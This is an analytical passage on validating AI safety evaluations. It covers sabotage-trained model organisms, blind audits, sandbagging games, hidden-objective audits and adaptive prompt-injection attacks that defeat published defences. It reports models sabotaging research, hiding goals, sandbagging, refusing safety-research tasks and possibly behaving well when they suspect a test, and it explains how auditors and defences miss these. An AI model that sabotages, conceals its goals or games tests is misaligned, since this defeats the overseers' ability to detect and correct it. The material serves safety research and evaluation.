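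Even a proper control of this kind will probably overestimate the sensitivity. A model without safety training gives open and complete answers, which are easy to recognise, whereas B's rare failures may be partial or may come after a paragraph that sounds like a refusal. Medical tests have the same problem when researchers validate them on very ill patients and doctors then use them on people with mild symptoms. It helps to include saved answers that are hedged or incomplete, and to report the sensitivity for each type separately. It is harder to know whether a model trained to misbehave resembles one that misbehaves without such training. These controls also cannot show that the attacks were strong enough to make B fail, because they test only whether the harness records a failure once it has happened.

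## Does catching a deliberately unsafe model show that a real one would be caught?

Suppose the laboratory wants model B to write the laboratory's research code but worries that B might secretly sabotage it. A's four failures can't serve as positive controls here because they were harmful answers, not sabotage, and researchers know of no released model that deliberately sabotages its developer. The laboratory therefore has to train a model to misbehave and see whether its auditors notice. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

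### Making saboteurs and blinding the auditor

Anthropic had cited its pre-release audits as evidence that Claude models were unlikely to sabotage the company. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those audits would catch a model that did. The researchers instructed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code to sabotage the company's work, and collected its responses to internal tasks. They then deleted the instructions and trained copies of the model on the responses, so that the copies learned to sabotage without being told to.

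This produced three saboteurs. One was trained on blatant sabotage and two on subtle sabotage, and one of those two was also trained on invented documents that gave Claude a motive. The researchers call all three *overt* because none was trained to evade an audit. Before using them as positive controls, the researchers checked that they did commit sabotage. On coding tasks kept out of the training, all three sometimes did damage that couldn't pass for a mistake, such as deleting data. Two benign models used as negative controls never did.

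An automated agent called Petri then ran about 2,100 simulated conversations, as it would in a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the paper and plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He wasn't told which models they were, which reduced the risk that he would read an ordinary mistake as sabotage. The blinding was only partial, though, because he knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a real auditor may not.

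Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Someone guessing at random would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were exactly three saboteurs.

Each audit of a whole model is one trial, so the thousands of conversations provide only five trials. The audit caught all three saboteurs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 37% on its sensitivity. It raised no false alarms on the two benign models, which gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on its false-alarm rate. Even these bounds are optimistic, because the saboteurs came from the same base model and shared much of their training data. The experiment shows that the audit can catch an overt saboteur, but it gives little evidence of how often it would.

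### What the automated auditor missed

Without Bowman, only one of the three saboteurs would have been caught. Petri's summary report and average scores clearly exposed the model that had learned blatant sabotage. The summaries for the other two didn't flag them as saboteurs, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

Petri's notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the overall summary left it out, and averaging the scores obscured it. For example, if 1% of a model's conversations contain clear sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour, while the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

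The benign models made the task harder than a real audit might be. They misbehaved more often than the released Sonnet 4.5, and one of them gave a plainly false report while acting as a monitor. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released model on average scores alone. Human review was therefore essential in this experiment, but it might not be for an overt saboteur among well-behaved models. A laboratory can't assume those conditions in advance, and reading the worst conversations takes little effort.

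### Two harder games

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an earlier blind game of this kind, run in 2025. The planted behaviour was an objective, to please *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judgement. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make 52 errors, all fictional, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and not to admit why. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned the general aim and not just 47 habits.

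Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. Those three could search the training data, and the fourth could not. This result should not be reported as a 75% detection rate, because all four teams audited the same model. The game measured how results varied between teams, not how they would vary between models. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and they had no benign model to audit, so the game could not measure false alarms.

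*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team built two sandbaggers and three benign decoys. The rules required proof that each sandbagger could do at least 10 percentage points better than it did in the test, with a significant result on McNemar's test. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three benign models and missed one sandbagger. After another 80 person-hours and with more access to the models, it got two right, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

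The difference from Bowman's perfect score is unsurprising, since AISI's red team was trying to win and Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in concealment. A detection rate therefore depends on both the audit and the type of control. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate any rate.

### How the training method changes the result

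A larger collection of controls can show how much the type of control matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and the others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives four versions of each behaviour.

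The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and set of tools.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool overall reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A laboratory that tested its audit only on the easiest group could therefore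 think the audit more than twice as sensitive as it would be on the hardest.

Detection also depended on the type of behaviour. Using only ordinary questioning, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

AuditBench has no benign models, so these percentages aren't harness sensitivities in the sense used for model B. The agent must make ten guesses about every target, so it would make ten accusations even against a safe model. Also, 16 repeats on one model are not 16 independent controls. The percentages are much better evidence of which controls are harder than of how often a company's full audit would succeed, especially since a stronger agent or a human auditor might do better.

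As in the saboteur audit, some failures occurred after the evidence had been found. One model grew steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. The agent had access to summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behavior for flattery and gave the wrong answer. A laboratory can look for this kind of failure by checking whether the evidence reached the auditor as well as whether the verdict was right.

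### Is planted behaviour easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour develops by itself. Much of the evidence for this comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which studied 33 models with planted behaviours or false beliefs. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model while both read the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference was enough to reveal what the extra training was about. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the model answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

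An AI auditor with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying its details. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training removed most of the trace. The trace is therefore probably a by-product of training on one narrow subject, and a behaviour that emerged from a company's normal, varied training might not leave one.

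This is a strong objection to using only narrowly trained models to validate a tool that reads a model's internals. It is weaker against the saboteur audit, where Bowman relied mostly on what the models did. But planting a behaviour can also make it easier to elicit. Given an empty prompt, Anthropic's reward-pleasing model revealed information about the fictional errors in 2.4% of its outputs. One of the researchers called this purely an artefact of the training and estimated that the rate would have been about 0% if the documents had been part of the model's original training. Treutlein and colleagues caution that some of the confessions in their audit might not occur in a more realistic saboteur, though Bowman also found openly harmful actions by all three saboteurs.

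But Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training may produce sandbaggers that are harder to detect than accidental ones, because a model that had to work out its own strategy might reveal it in its written reasoning. So a planted model gives neither a reliable upper nor lower limit on how detectable a real one would be. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many types of control, since nobody knows which type future models will resemble.

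### When a model recognises the test

An overt saboteur misbehaves often enough in a test for an auditor to see it. A real one might behave well whenever it detected a test, leaving the audit nothing to detect. Suppose an audit catches 90% of saboteurs that behave the same whether or not they are being tested. If half of real saboteurs would detect the audit and behave well throughout, it would catch only 45% of real saboteurs, and testing it on more overt saboteurs would not reveal the drop.

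In one conversation from the saboteur audit, an employee told a saboteur to deploy another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur correctly refused, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test. A judge that scored only the action would have recorded a pass. Treutlein and colleagues suggest future work on saboteurs that can recognise a test.

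METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the *alignment assessment*, the set of tests, audits and monitoring used to look for dangerous goals. METR expects that models can tell that many of the test scenarios are artificial. It also lists some less serious misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had missed. Nobody planted this misbehaviour, so it shows that the assessment's sensitivity to at least some natural misbehaviour is below 100%. It doesn't show how far below, or whether the same is true of more dangerous kinds.

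METR also complains that Anthropic never stated how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted as evidence of a dangerous goal. This resembles choosing an equivalence margin after seeing the data.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* from February 2026 makes three claims about whether Opus 4.6 has dangerous goals that it pursues consistently: the company's training is unlikely to produce such goals, the assessment found none, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. The report says that none of these claims is sufficient on its own.

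Several pieces of evidence support the claim about training without depending on planted models being realistic. Earlier Claude models did high-stakes work for many users, and any consistent dangerous goal would probably have produced warning signs. Anthropic also avoids training tasks that reward seeking power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every training environment for this risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. METR learned that the rating failed to run on 4% of the environments, but Anthropic staff checked those and found nothing more worrying.

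Anthropic found good controls hard to make, and argues that if a subtle, consistent saboteur is hard to make on purpose, one is less likely to appear by accident. Models trained with small changes to the normal process misbehaved inconsistently. Models that had learned to lie usually admitted it under questioning. The reward-pleasing model needed heavy-handed training to acquire its objective and more training to stop confessing it. Anthropic's argument is a good one for accidents in training that stays close to the current process. Anthropic calls it "some evidence" and acknowledges that most of the experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6.

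METR accepts much of this and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible". But it is "uncertain" whether the model can hide dangerous goals, and says it would have been less confident overall if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

The two positions are compatible if most of the confidence comes from outside the audit. Suppose the odds of a dangerous goal were 1 to 1,000 before the audit, and the audit would catch half of the models with such a goal and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the odds to 1 to 2,000. The risk would then be very low, mostly because it was already very low before the audit. This reasoning is legitimate, but it weakens as models change. Anthropic says it can't be used to declare all future models safe, and METR thought the changes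 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might already be too large for Opus 4.5's record to provide strong reassurance.

### Reading a count of zero

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its tasks gave it chances to sabotage safety research, such as a project to make models less inclined to preserve themselves, and sometimes the research would change the model itself. An automated judge flagged a few cases as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases in which the model had given a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

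Most of the study's controls concerned realism. The researchers took ordinary coding tasks from AISI's own use of Claude, ran them through the test setup, and asked models to tell the results from the real records. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the setup itself looks fairly realistic. But models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the scenarios were more sensitive and the stakes higher. The researchers also varied the purpose of the research and whether it threatened the model, which helped explain why models refused some tasks.

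Souly and colleagues didn't test their setup on a model known to sabotage research. They note that having no confirmed sabotage made it hard to tune the judge, and reviewing flagged cases can't show how many cases of sabotage the judge missed. Because the sensitivity is unknown, finding no confirmed sabotage puts no upper bound on its rate. Refusals weaken the result further, because Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined the safety research, and a model that declines a task can't covertly sabotage it. The result is still evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage in these scenarios. Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence" for the early Opus 4.5 and say that they might not catch a model that did have a tendency to sabotage research.

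UK AISI's follow-up on four newer Claude models removed some of these doubts. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reports no spontaneous sabotage, over 297 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and the harness caught every case, the upper bound on each model's rate of spontaneous sabotage would be 1.0%. The real bound is higher because the scenarios reuse a smaller set of research aims and methods. The two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused, which gave them more opportunities to misbehave, although every model sometimes left a task partly unfinished.

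The follow-up also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt that another model had started. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI doesn't present this test as a positive control, but it partly serves as one because it shows that the setup can record sabotage by a real model. It doesn't measure sensitivity, since nobody knows how many continuations the graders missed. AISI could measure that by giving the graders complete sabotage attempts from the other model, mixed with honest work. That still wouldn't show whether the unprompted scenarios give a model enough reason to start sabotage.

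A model may also recognize a continuation test by noticing that it didn't write the earlier steps. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish inserted text from their own at rates above chance, and recommends measuring this ability in any test that relies on inserted text. AISI did so, and in the full report Kirk, Souly and colleagues found that this awareness was low in all four models, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

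The concern that models recognize the test as a whole is harder to dismiss. Opus 4.7, the only model with no sabotage in either test, also showed notably elevated unprompted awareness that it might be in a test. AISI's two zeros could mean that it is the least inclined of the four models to sabotage research, or that it behaved better because it suspected a test.

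## How much worse do defences do against attackers who adapt?

Even a large test with a sensitive harness doesn't show how model B would do against stronger attacks than the ones in the test. Researchers can measure how much this matters by taking defences that did well in their developers' tests and attacking them with methods chosen for each one. They first did this systematically with programs that label images.

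### Image classifiers

An *adversarial example* is an input, typically an image, changed so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who can see inside the classifier usually relies on *gradients*, which show how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers completely defeated six of these, reducing their accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh.

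The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better known of the two performed as well as claimed, but that claim was modest, since the classifier still mislabelled 53% of the attacked images.

Hardly any developers of defences against adversarial examples tested them against an adaptive attacker in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The team re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated all 13, although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. Most were no better than no defence. Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

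Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, so they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks. But they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, so the fact that all 13 failed can't be used to estimate the share of published defences that would fail.

A few defences have lasted, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists training on adversarial examples and methods with a mathematical guarantee. Training on adversarial examples makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and the guarantees typically cover only changes too small for people to notice.

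### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers moved on to language models, many went back to testing defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or ran general-purpose attacks with a small budget. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, described these tests as worse than those for image classifiers a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published or commercial defences of four kinds:

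- *Prompting* defences add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the input, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt that a computer has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- *Training* defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. The team tested Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- *Filters* are separate models that check what goes into or comes out of the main model. The team tested Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
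- *Secret-knowledge* defences run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The team tested Data Sentinel and MELON.

The researchers considered three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the attacker can see the model's parameters and calculate gradients. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output, as an ordinary user would.

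They used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result and using the best attempts to make better ones:

- *Gradient* attacks use white-box access to work out which words to change. The researchers found them unreliable for text and used them only against RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to attack by rewarding it for progress. For each target, this attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts, and it could read how the defence worked in the paper that introduced it.
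- *Search* has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite earlier attempts while a second model scores them from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times.
- *Human* attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the AI agent work, see whether their attack had succeeded and try again.

The team checked all the successful attacks by hand. This negative control was necessary because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without defeating the defence.

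### Fixed and adaptive results

The original papers reported ASRs near zero for most of the 12 defences. Reinforcement learning attacks reached ASRs of 98% against RPO on HarmBench and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tried. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

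The team tested the other eight on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent does everyday office tasks and some of the material it reads contains a prompt injection. Each cell in the table gives the ASR of one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, followed by the ASR of the search. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against prompt injection, so the top cell in its column shows how that defence did alone.

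| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
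| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The GPT-5 Mini column is the closest real counterpart to model B. The fixed attack never succeeded, even with no added defence. The search succeeded on 75% of scenarios. If the team ran the fixed attack on the same 80 scenarios as the search, zero successes would give an upper bound of 3.7% on the failure rate, but only for that attack. The fixed attack also couldn't show whether any of the seven added defences helped GPT-5 Mini, because the ASR was already zero without them.

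Nasr and colleagues summarise the result for the two prompting defences as a fixed ASR "as low as 1%" against more than 95% for the search. This makes the defences look better on the fixed attack than they usually were. In the detailed results, the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which had a fixed ASR of only 5% on its own. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the fixed ASR only from 30% to 28%. MetaSecAlign itself is a clearer example of a defence that did well until the attacker adapted. Its published ASR on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search reached 96%.

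PIGuard was the most resistant defence overall, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time on Gemini. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any description of how the defence worked and 95% with a full description. Some of PIGuard's resistance came with a loss of useful work. Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

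The researchers conclude that the prompting defences make a model no more robust than having no defence. Their results support this for Gemini and Llama, but Spotlighting lowered GPT-5 Mini's ASR under search from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, that 28-point difference is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. Luck in the search could still explain part of it, because results vary a lot from run to run and the team ran the search only once per scenario. They expect a bigger budget to give a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

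### People against search

The human competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing one of the defences with one of several models. The search succeeded on 69% of the scenarios, and at least one person succeeded on each. A laboratory that relied on this search alone would have missed weaknesses in almost a third of them.

But this comparison is between one run of the search and a crowd, often of hundreds of people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is good evidence that a large group of motivated people can find attacks that one automated run misses, but much weaker evidence that a typical skilled person is better than the search.

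The competition's attack success rate (ASR) depends greatly on whether you count scenarios or submissions, though both measures are correct. People eventually beat every challenge, which gives an ASR of 100% per scenario. Most submissions failed, however. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% on the same task without MELON.

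The rates per submission are also poor measures of how well a defence works. With PromptGuard, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, but a filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The competition gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations, and one good idea could produce many successes.

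### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences. They warn that the attack success rates are not necessarily comparable. For example, Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71% come from different attacks on different kinds of task, so they don't show which defence is better.

The team also gave its attackers large budgets, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. The search was allowed up to 800 queries, but its successes typically needed far fewer. The median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46 on Gemini, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, but they show that many of the successful attacks were within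 reach of an attacker with little money, provided that nobody noticed the failed attempts.

The fixed results on AgentDojo come from a single attack template, while the adaptive search tried hundreds of attacks. Some of the gap between them might therefore come from the number of attacks tried rather than from adapting. A fairer comparison would give a fixed list of attacks and an adaptive attacker the same number of attempts.

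Perhaps the study's most important limit is that it left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material. A prompt injection can't change a plan already made, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers also say that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Leaving them out was reasonable in a study of how developers test defences, but it means that the failure of all 12 tested defences doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

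### Re-tests and new defences in 2026

Several later studies found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested existing defences on two small open models with several fixed and adaptive attacks, and used the most successful attack of each type for each defence. The average ASR rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well against the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on such defences succeeded up to 50% of the time.

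Taking the best of several fixed attacks is fairer than using only one, which probably explains part of the difference from Nasr's results. The attackers and models also differed. The study's researchers were introducing a rival defence, so they had an interest in showing that the older ones fail, but they found a smaller gap than Nasr did, which doesn't suggest that they exaggerated.

In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), a language model reports the verdict of a logic program, and an attacker tries to make it report the opposite. Adding protective instructions lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 61% to 14%. Two attacks written to overcome those instructions succeeded 22% and 43% of the time. The instructions may still have helped, but a developer who tested them only on the fixed attacks could have underestimated the risk by a factor of three.

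*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups and eventually defeated every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all leaked all three secrets. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user could see it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

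If the 15,000 attacks were independent, zero leaks would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate. The real bound is higher, because one attacking program produced the attacks by building on its earlier attempts. This kind of check is also easiest to write when the developer knows exactly what has to stay secret. It is harder to write for a benchmark like HarmBench, where a harmful answer can take countless forms.

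Another defence outside the model, Progent, did well in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). It enforces rules about which actions an agent may take. The standard attack had an average ASR of 4.2% against Progent, and an attack written specifically for it had an ASR of 2.6%. The result is more convincing because the researchers hadn't developed Progent themselves. But they tried only one type of adaptive attack, and it may have been a poor one, since it did no better than the standard attack. They call the contrast with defences inside the model suggestive rather than conclusive.

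Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed, from 47.5% to 20.8% in a set of tasks based on the messaging program Slack, and from 56.3% to 28.5% in a set of general office tasks. The agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. For a company choosing a defence, the drop in completed tasks may matter more than the difference between 4.2% and 2.6%.

Developers who have designed defences since Nasr's paper often include their own adaptive tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports an attack adapted from Nasr's. Several older defences did much worse against this attack than against fixed ones, whereas its ASR against AttriGuard was 6.56% on a Gemini model and 9.84% on a Llama model. A larger budget didn't raise either figure. The two percentages match 4 and 6 successes in 61 scenarios. If that was the size of the test, the 95% intervals extend to about 16% and 20%, still far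 below most of Nasr's results.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, so the attack success rate (ASR) roughly doubled, from 6% to 13%. None of the 12 adaptive attempts to gain control over what actions the system would authorise succeeded, but with so few attempts, the upper bound on their true success rate is 22%.

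PIPETTE is the newest of these defences. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the two small models that PIPETTE's developers trained. Attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The developers chose those 40 because simple attacks had worked on them against an undefended model, so the increase combines the effects of adaptation and harder cases. With so few tasks, 4 successes in 40 are also compatible with a true rate of almost 24%.

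These three defences look much stronger than the 12 that Nasr's team attacked. However, their own developers ran the tests, and the image classifiers that Tramèr's team defeated in 2020 had mostly passed their developers' tests too. The low figures are a good reason for outsiders to test these defences next, but they aren't yet comparable to the results of an independent attack. Another paper, *RAISED* (October 2026), claims only that its defence resists fixed attacks, because the adaptive attack its developers tried mostly failed to start.

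### Success by number of attempts

AI companies have also become less confident in fixed tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced an automated attacker that the company had trained partly because its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests, doing so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement. The same month, Anthropic cited Nasr's paper in its system card for Claude Opus 5 and warned that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

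Anthropic's card reports results per attempt and per scenario, counting a scenario as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning on. The last column shows results with added safeguards that inspect incoming material and, for the browser, also block dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios | Opus 5, attempts | Opus 5, scenarios | Opus 5 with safeguards, scenarios |
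|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke a third of the scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about two thirds of them. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios, and an attacker who found one of these would have a much better chance than 0.56%. In the computer-use test, all the successes came from a single scenario.

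The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large in all three settings, and most of it is probably real. However, the attacker in the coding test, a program called Shade from Gray Swan, had practised on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. The card doesn't name those earlier models. If they included Opus 4.8, the attacker had practised on it but not on Opus 5, which would exaggerate the improvement. The card states no such limitation for the computer-use and browser tests, though the computer-use test has only 14 scenarios.

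The safeguards did best in the browser test, where no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The upper bound on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed is 2.3%, and it applies only to attackers who have ten attempts and use methods like those in the test. Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life in one way, because real attackers don't know exactly how a company has set up the model and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair point about ordinary attackers, but it is less reassuring about someone who can practise privately on a copy of the same product.

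The card also includes a benchmark of attacks collected in an earlier red-teaming competition. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. In the adaptive browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 did much worse than Sonnet 5. Attackers broke 71 of 129 scenarios with Mythos 5 and 9 with Sonnet 5. The two models did about equally well in the coding test, so the reversal may have as much to do with browsers as with adaptation. Either way, a customer who chose between them on the benchmark alone could have picked the model that was far easier to attack in a browser.

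In older results from a Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate of strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If each attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would have been 99%. As with Opus 5, some targets were much harder than others, so the success rate after one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate after 100.

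The newest public figures also come from Gray Swan, which launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest prompt-injection rate, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also tests privately for AI companies. The wide range helps compare models under the same test, but neither news report states whether the attacks adapted to each model, so a determined attacker might succeed against Gemini 4 Argon far more often than 2.3% of the time.

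## Why do results on fixed attack sets fail to carry over, and what can they still show?

The attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed attack set estimates the average chance that an attack in the set will get the model to comply. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the practical risk depends on the highest chance among all the attacks they can find within their budget of time, money and queries. That highest chance can be close to one even when the average is close to zero, so a low ASR does not put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success.

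Suppose that the laboratory's 100 prompts consist of four harmful requests, each written in 25 attack styles. Model A refuses all four requests in 24 of the styles and complies with all four in the other, so its ASR is 4%. An attacker who tries the styles in random order needs 13 attempts on average, and 25 at most, to find the one that works, and can then get all four requests through on the first attempt. The laboratory then trains model B to refuse requests in that style, which reduces the ASR to 0%. If a 26th style works on B, an attacker who finds it can again get all four requests through, but B's ASR on the 100 prompts is still 0%.

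The average ASR on a fixed set is still useful as a lower bound on the ASR of the best available attack, because anyone who has the list can use the attacks on it. A high ASR on a fixed set is therefore strong evidence against a model, but a low one is only weak evidence in its favour. Nasr's team found an extreme case in GPT-5 Mini, where the ASR rose from 0% with a fixed attack to 75% with an adaptive search. The gap between the average and the best attack depends on where the list came from and what developers have done with it since.

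### Attacks collected against older models

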